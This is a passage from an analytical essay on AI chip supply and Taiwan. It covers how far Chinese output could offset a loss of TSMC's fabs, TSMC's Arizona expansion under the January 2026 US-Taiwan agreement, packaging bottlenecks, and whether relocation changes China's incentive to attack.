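| New supply from Chinese fabs | None | Roughly 0.5 to 1 million a year |

The last figure starts from a September 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI processors in 2026. Each counts as about 0.8 of an H100, and smaller Chinese companies add some more. The licensed chips are the nearly 879,000 that the Commerce Department approved for China, each counted as one H100 because the H200 calculates no faster.

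Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about new chips. The United States would lose almost all of its supply and China perhaps half. This matters because the total has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch's figures. At that rate, 70 percent of the chips in use at any time are less than a year old.

Chips already in data centres would keep running, however, and America has far more of them than China. The next table gives the time China would need to catch up if nobody else made any accelerators and no chips broke. The first row uses the gap at the end of 2025. In the second, the world total keeps growing at the same rate through 2026 and each country keeps its share.

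| Gap when the fabs are lost | China makes 1 million a year | China starts at 0.5 million and doubles output every year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 9 years | A little over 4 years |
| 30 million | 30 years | Almost 6 years |

The later the loss comes, the longer the time is, even if China's output doubles every year. Doubling would be hard in a war because Chinese fabs would probably lose their Dutch and Japanese machines, servicing and chemicals, and would be short of high-bandwidth memory.

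Some of the assumptions favour the United States because they leave out chip failures. If a tenth of chips failed each year, half of today's stock would be gone in under seven years. Other assumptions favour China because they leave out the advanced chips that Samsung and Intel would still be making, and the possibility that other countries would replace Taiwan's fabs in about five years. On most of these assumptions, production outside China would recover before China caught up.

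### Whether a state that is behind could gain

China could gain from the loss of the fabs without catching up completely. If the fabs had been lost at the end of 2025 and China had kept making chips equivalent to a million H100s a year, the American lead would have shrunk from about five to one to about two to one in three years. Without the loss, the lead would probably have grown. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, estimated in late 2025 that Huawei's output of computing power was about 5 percent of Nvidia's and would fall to 2 percent by 2027.

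How much China would gain by destroying the fabs to delay American AI depends on what its leaders think AI will do. If they see AI mainly as an industry, they would be giving up a large part of their own economy to make their rival poorer as well. If they believe that the country with the best AI will soon be able to dominate the others, a delay might seem worth almost any economic loss. But a country that close to dominance may already have the computing power it needs. In a war, the American government could also take over data centres that now serve paying customers and use them for research and weapons. Destroying the fabs helps a state that is behind only if the decisive AI systems are still several years away and need far more chips than the leading country already has.

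Export controls may strengthen this motive and weaken the silicon shield. *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, an April 2026 Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, suggests that the controls have left China with less to lose by disrupting the supply chain that the United States depends on.

Disabling the fabs would still be very damaging and risky for China. Chinese factories need Taiwan's ordinary chips as well as its advanced ones, and an attack on the fabs would be an attack on Taiwan, with the same risk of American intervention as an invasion. Japan might intervene too. According to the column, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in 2025 that a Chinese attack could be a "survival-threatening situation", the legal condition for using Japanese forces. Untraceable sabotage would be less risky, but accidents on that scale are rare and China would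 be the first suspect. The Chinese government also says that Taiwan is part of China, so it would be destroying what it regards as its own country's best industry.

Starting a war to slow down American AI therefore looks like a bad choice for China. But if a war had begun for other reasons, China would already have suffered much of the harm that makes starting one unattractive. If China were losing, it would no longer expect to own the fabs, and destroying them would at least deny them to the United States. If China were winning, American leaders would have reason to destroy the fabs to keep China from taking them, just as the United States bombed the uranium plant at Oranienburg in 1945 to keep it from the Soviet Union.

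## Moving production to the United States

A fab in Arizona is about 11,000 kilometres from Taiwan, in a country with nuclear weapons. China could not occupy or blockade it, and could bomb it only by attacking the United States. The United States lost its monopoly on uranium enrichment when its customers built their own plants. For chips, the United States is the customer and wants the dominant supplier to build plants on American soil.

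### The January 2026 agreement

The United States and Taiwan signed a trade and investment agreement on 15 January 2026. *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*, a U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet, sets out the main terms. Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan's government will guarantee at least another $250 billion of credit, so it will cover lenders' losses but will not lend the money itself. In return, the United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent.

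The fact sheet calls the company investments new, but Tom's Hardware reports that they include $100 billion that TSMC had already promised in March 2025. The law firm Thompson Hine (2026) pointed out that the two governments did not release the text at signing, so outsiders could not check.

If the United States puts tariffs on chips, the agreement also lets companies that build fabs there import some chips duty-free. Suppose a Taiwanese company is building an American fab for 100,000 wafers a year. It may import chips equivalent to 250,000 wafers duty-free during construction, and 150,000 afterward. Once the fab is finished, a company that used its whole allowance would make 40 percent of its American supply in the United States.

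Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the same figure, perhaps by coincidence, when he said he aimed to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. *All-In on AI* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, instead describes the goal as meeting 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips from domestic fabs by the end of Trump's term. Taiwan has about 21 percent of the world's chip capacity, so Lutnick's version would move about 8 percent of world capacity, nearly as much as the United States has now. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, answered in February that moving 40 percent of the island's capacity was "impossible". Taiwan could help meet the goal Stimson describes by building more of its new fabs in America, without closing any at home.

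The United States kept up the pressure in July by imposing a 10 percent tariff on some Taiwanese products, though Cheng said the rate was not final (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026)). In September Lutnick said that tariffs were coming for chip companies that do not manufacture in the United States. Tien Wu of ASE, the largest chip packaging company, said of moving production abroad, "I don't think we have a choice not to do that" (The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026)). By then Taiwanese companies were planning to invest $20 billion in the United States on top of an earlier $35 billion (Taipei Times' *Taiwan firms plan new US investment* (2026)).

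TSMC pledged another $100 billion for Arizona in July, raising its own total to $265 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the increase to the January agreement and counts 12 planned fabs and packaging plants. But TSMC began building in Arizona under President Biden, with subsidies from his CHIPS Act (The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026)). TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told an analyst that the timetable for the $265 billion would depend on the market (TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)).

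Demand for AI chips has probably done as much as the tariffs to move production to the United States. Industry executives told Mickle that American-made chips cost over 25 percent more, and for years customers would not commit to buying them. By 2026 those customers were short of chips, and TSMC's gross margin was about two-thirds. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce that margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in the next few years and by 3 to 4 later, which it can easily afford.

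### What runs in Arizona

The first fab started volume production in late 2024 and made a $514 million profit in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026). The table adds dates from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) and from TSMC's October 2026 earnings call (Chinese transcript in Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会*, 2026).

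| Plant | Process | State in late 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building finished, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and A16, a refinement of it | Under construction, machines due in September 2027 | 2028 at the earliest |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm or newer | Site preparation | No firm date |
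| First advanced packaging plant | – | Planned; TSMC was seeking a permit in January | No firm date |

Trump was due to speak on 4 December at the groundbreaking for a fifth phase. TSMC is also considering a $22 billion plant in Texas, according to *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings* (Mencinger, 2026). The company has discussed using capacity at Terafab, the fab that Elon Musk's companies plan to build, but insists on running any shared plant itself.

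TSMC does not publish the first fab's output, but when it announced the project in 2020, it planned for 20,000 wafers a month. That would be about 1.4 percent of the company's total capacity, though a much larger share of its 4 nm production.

Nvidia began making its Blackwell AI processors in Phoenix in October 2025, but the wafers had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. Most of them probably still do. Focus Taiwan reported in January 2026 that TSMC was only applying for permission to build a packaging plant in Arizona, and Amkor, an American packaging company, does not expect to start production at its own Arizona plant until early 2028. Until one of these plants opens, processors made in Phoenix have to go to Taiwan and back before American data centres can use them.

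The Arizona project is short of water, electricity, visas and skilled workers. TSMC wants its Taiwanese suppliers of chemicals and equipment to follow it, but Taiwan's National Development Council says this would require changes to the rules. But TSMC now builds overseas fabs in four or five quarters, down from about six, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026).

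### Two generations behind

Taiwan's government restricts which processes its chipmakers may run abroad. The rule used to require overseas fabs to stay at least one generation behind the newest process in Taiwan. In late 2025 Taiwanese officials described the required gap as two generations, or "N-2", where N is the newest. The rule is meant to keep the latest technology and the engineers who develop it in Taiwan. After TSMC's July announcement, the Cabinet repeated that the company's most advanced technology would stay in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026).

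The next table compares the rule with TSMC's schedule. The 4 nm process belongs to the 5 nm generation, and A14 is the full generation after 2 nm.

| End of year | Newest in volume in Taiwan | Newest in volume in Arizona | Generations behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3 nm | 4 nm | 1 |
| 2026 | 2 nm | 4 nm | 2 |
| 2027 | 2 nm and perhaps A16 | 3 nm | 1, or 2 if A16 counts as a generation |
| 2028 | A14 | 2 nm, if the third fab is on time | 1, or 2 if A16 counts |

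Arizona would break the rule in 2027 if officials counted generations strictly. But they could make the schedule fit by treating A16 as a separate generation, or by counting from a process that TSMC is still developing. The rule is therefore unlikely to stop a fab that both governments want.

It also hurts the United States less in AI than in phones, because phone processors usually move to a new process first. Nvidia was still making Blackwell on a 4 nm process when 2 nm production began. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, needs 3 nm, so Arizona cannot make it before 2027.

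The larger effect of losing Taiwan would come later, because TSMC develops its new processes there. Wei says that developing a process like A14, building the capacity and reaching high volume takes five to seven years. The Arizona fabs could keep making the chips they already made, but the next generation might be delayed by years. TSMC plans a research centre in Arizona, which could shorten the delay if enough of its engineers moved there.

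### How much of the AI chip supply would survive

Projections of the American share of chip production depend on which chips and companies are counted. SEMI, the industry's global association, expects the United States to make only 10 percent of the world's chips in 2030, about the same as in 2020, because other countries are building factories too (Mickle). Hartware, citing Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, reports that about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below could be in the United States by 2030. Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association projected in 2024 that the country would have 28 percent of the world's capacity below 10 nm by 2032. All three projections came before the extra $100 billion of July 2026.

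None of them shows how many AI accelerators the United States could get without Taiwan. The supply of processors, packaging or memory, whichever is scarcest, limits the total.

Even Arizona's small output could supply many AI processors. Each wafer holds about 60 large ones. If 70 percent of them work, 20,000 wafers a month yield about 10 million processors a year, each roughly equal to an Nvidia H100. At the growth rate Epoch AI found, the world's stock of AI chips would rise from the equivalent of 15 million H100s to about 50 million during 2026. The first Arizona fab could therefore have made nearly 30 percent of the year's new supply if it had made no chips for phones or ordinary computers.

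Packaging sets a much lower limit. TSMC does about 90 percent of it, almost all in Taiwan, which leaves at most 10 percent elsewhere. Samsung has about a third of the memory market and doesn't need control chips from TSMC, so memory would not be the first shortage unless the war reached Korea.

For 2030, the table assumes that TSMC makes 90 percent of AI processors, with 30 percent of that share made in Arizona, and that Samsung and Intel make the other 10 percent outside Taiwan. The share made outside Taiwan is then 0.9 × 30 + 10, or 37 percent. The two packaging figures for 2030 are guesses, one for plants that open late and one for plants that open on time. The memory figure assumes that SK hynix can get some of its control chips from Arizona.

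| Share of supply that does not need Taiwan | End of 2026 | 2030, packaging late | 2030, packaging on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 30% | 37% | 37% |
| Packaging | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Memory | At least 33% | 50% | 50% |
| Complete accelerators | 10% | 20% | 37% |

In the first months of a war, supply would fall below these figures, because engineers would have to switch lines to new products and wait for the first wafers. The table also assumes that Arizona could run without Taiwanese spare parts, chemicals and advice. But the American government could order the Arizona fabs to make AI processors first, so packaging would probably still be the limit in 2030 even if the fabs opened late.

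Another fab in Arizona would therefore not increase the number of accelerators that could be made during a war until more of them can be packaged outside Taiwan. Packaging plants also cost less than fabs. TSMC plans to spend 70 to 80 percent of its 2026 capital budget on advanced processes, and only 10 to 20 percent on packaging, testing, mask-making and other items combined. If the aim is to keep AI chips in supply through a war, the next few billion dollars would be better spent on a packaging plant in Arizona than on another fab.

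### Would Taiwan be less safe?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider American dependence on Taiwan a serious weakness and recommend making AI chips in the United States so that more chip production would survive a war. Pham and Scholten are more concerned with how likely a war is, because they fear that moving production would make the United States less willing to defend Taiwan.

Moving production to the United States could reduce the chip supply the country would lose in a war over Taiwan, but it could also make war more likely. As a rough illustration, suppose that losing Taiwan would cut the US supply of AI chips by 90 percent now and 63 percent in 2030, and that the chance of war is 2 percent a year. The expected loss is now 1.8 percent of supply a year. If relocation raised the chance of war to 2.9 percent a year by 2030, the expected loss would be about the same, and Taiwan would be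 in much greater danger. Nobody can measure the chance of war that precisely, but relocation could fail to reduce the expected loss even if war remained unlikely.

Pham and Scholten call a TSMC fab in Arizona sensible "friendshoring", which spreads production among allies, and object only to copying the entire supply chain inside the United States. Plans for American production fall somewhere between the two. SemiWiki quotes Wei as saying in January that TSMC was creating an "independent Gigafab cluster" in Arizona, and Taiwan is raising money for industrial parks where AI hardware makers could set up a full American supply chain. But the scanners will still come from the Netherlands and most of the high-bandwidth memory from Korea, even if SK hynix completes its American plants.

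Whether replacement fabs are built in one country or several matters less for Taiwan than for the network as a whole. If TSMC's production spread to Arizona, Japan and Germany, China would still depend on Dutch machines and American software, as Pham and Scholten want. But the allies would have less reason to fight for Taiwan, just as they would if production moved to a single country.

The Stimson Center is more hopeful. It argues that joint investment on this scale could tie American interests more closely to Taiwan's, and that the United States will still have to buy most of its advanced chips from Taiwan for years. It also points to the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led pact on AI supply chains that Taiwan has endorsed but hasn't signed. The Center concedes that American pressure to move production has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States.

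Investment in Arizona ties the United States to TSMC, but not necessarily to Taiwan. If TSMC moved its engineers and research to Phoenix, the United States could lose Taiwan and still keep its investment. As long as the research stays in Taiwan, every new American fab depends on the island for its next process, so American interests in Taiwan grow with the investment. The Stimson Center's argument therefore works best if Taiwan can enforce something like the two-generation rule, which American officials have good reason to want weakened.

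### Whether China has reason to hurry

China's leaders can also see the Arizona schedule. They have a reason to wait if they think relocation will make the United States less willing to defend Taiwan, but a reason to hurry if they would gain less from attacking later.

Japan in 1941 is the clearest case of a state hurrying to attack. The United States cut off Japan's oil that summer, and its navy had enough for perhaps two years. Japanese commanders expected to be weaker every month, so they attacked in December. Copeland's theory about leaders who expect to lose a supply fits this case well.

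Moving fabs to Arizona does not cut off China's supply in the same way, since TSMC could sell to Chinese customers from either place. New export controls come closer to doing so. *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said the government would make it a crime to ship restricted AI hardware to China, partly because of commitments in the trade deal. This would mainly close a black market in goods that the United States already restricts. If China expected Taiwan to also restrict ordinary chips later, Copeland's theory would predict more danger.

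In the invented example from the discussion of the silicon shield, an attack now was worth −21 to China. Suppose that by 2030 China's dependence on the chips falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the chance of American intervention falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and running fabs are worth 20 instead of 40 because newer ones exist elsewhere. An attack would then be worth 60 + 2 − 7.5 − 40 − 18 = −3.5. China would still lose by attacking, but much less than it would now.

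Another term, H, is the value to China of depriving the United States of AI chips. H falls over time because more of the American supply would survive.

| Assumption | Attack now | Attack in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| H is zero | −21 | −3.5 |
| H is 30 now and 10 in 2030 | +9 | +6.5 |
| The same, but the chance of American intervention stays at 0.5 | +9 | −5.5 |

China does best to wait if H is zero and to attack now if H is high. In the latter case, the advantage of attacking early is larger if the United States would defend Taiwan whatever happens to the chips, because that commitment removes the main benefit of waiting. A firm American commitment normally deters an attack, but here it would deter an early one only if it raised the chance of intervention today.

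H would be high only if China's leaders thought that AI would soon decide which country dominates and that the United States did not yet have enough chips to win. These leaders may become more convinced that AI will be decisive as AI systems improve, so the danger could grow while chip production in Arizona is meant to be reducing it.

It is also unclear when American dependence on Taiwan will end, so China has no clear date to act before. TSMC is building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and only five or six abroad, as 周佳蓉 (2026) reports in *台積電法說四大焦點*. Even if the American share of production rises, the United States may buy more chips from Taiwan in 2030 than it does today. The Arizona plants are likely to be delayed, and China would have to guess by how long if it timed a war to their construction.

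Waiting also fits China's preference for taking Taiwan without a war. If Taiwanese people come to believe that the United States cares more about their fabs than their safety, more of them may see a settlement with China as the lesser risk. American officials can influence that belief faster than they can move production. When they describe relocation as a way to stop needing Taiwan, they make Taiwanese people more likely to doubt them and give China another reason to wait.
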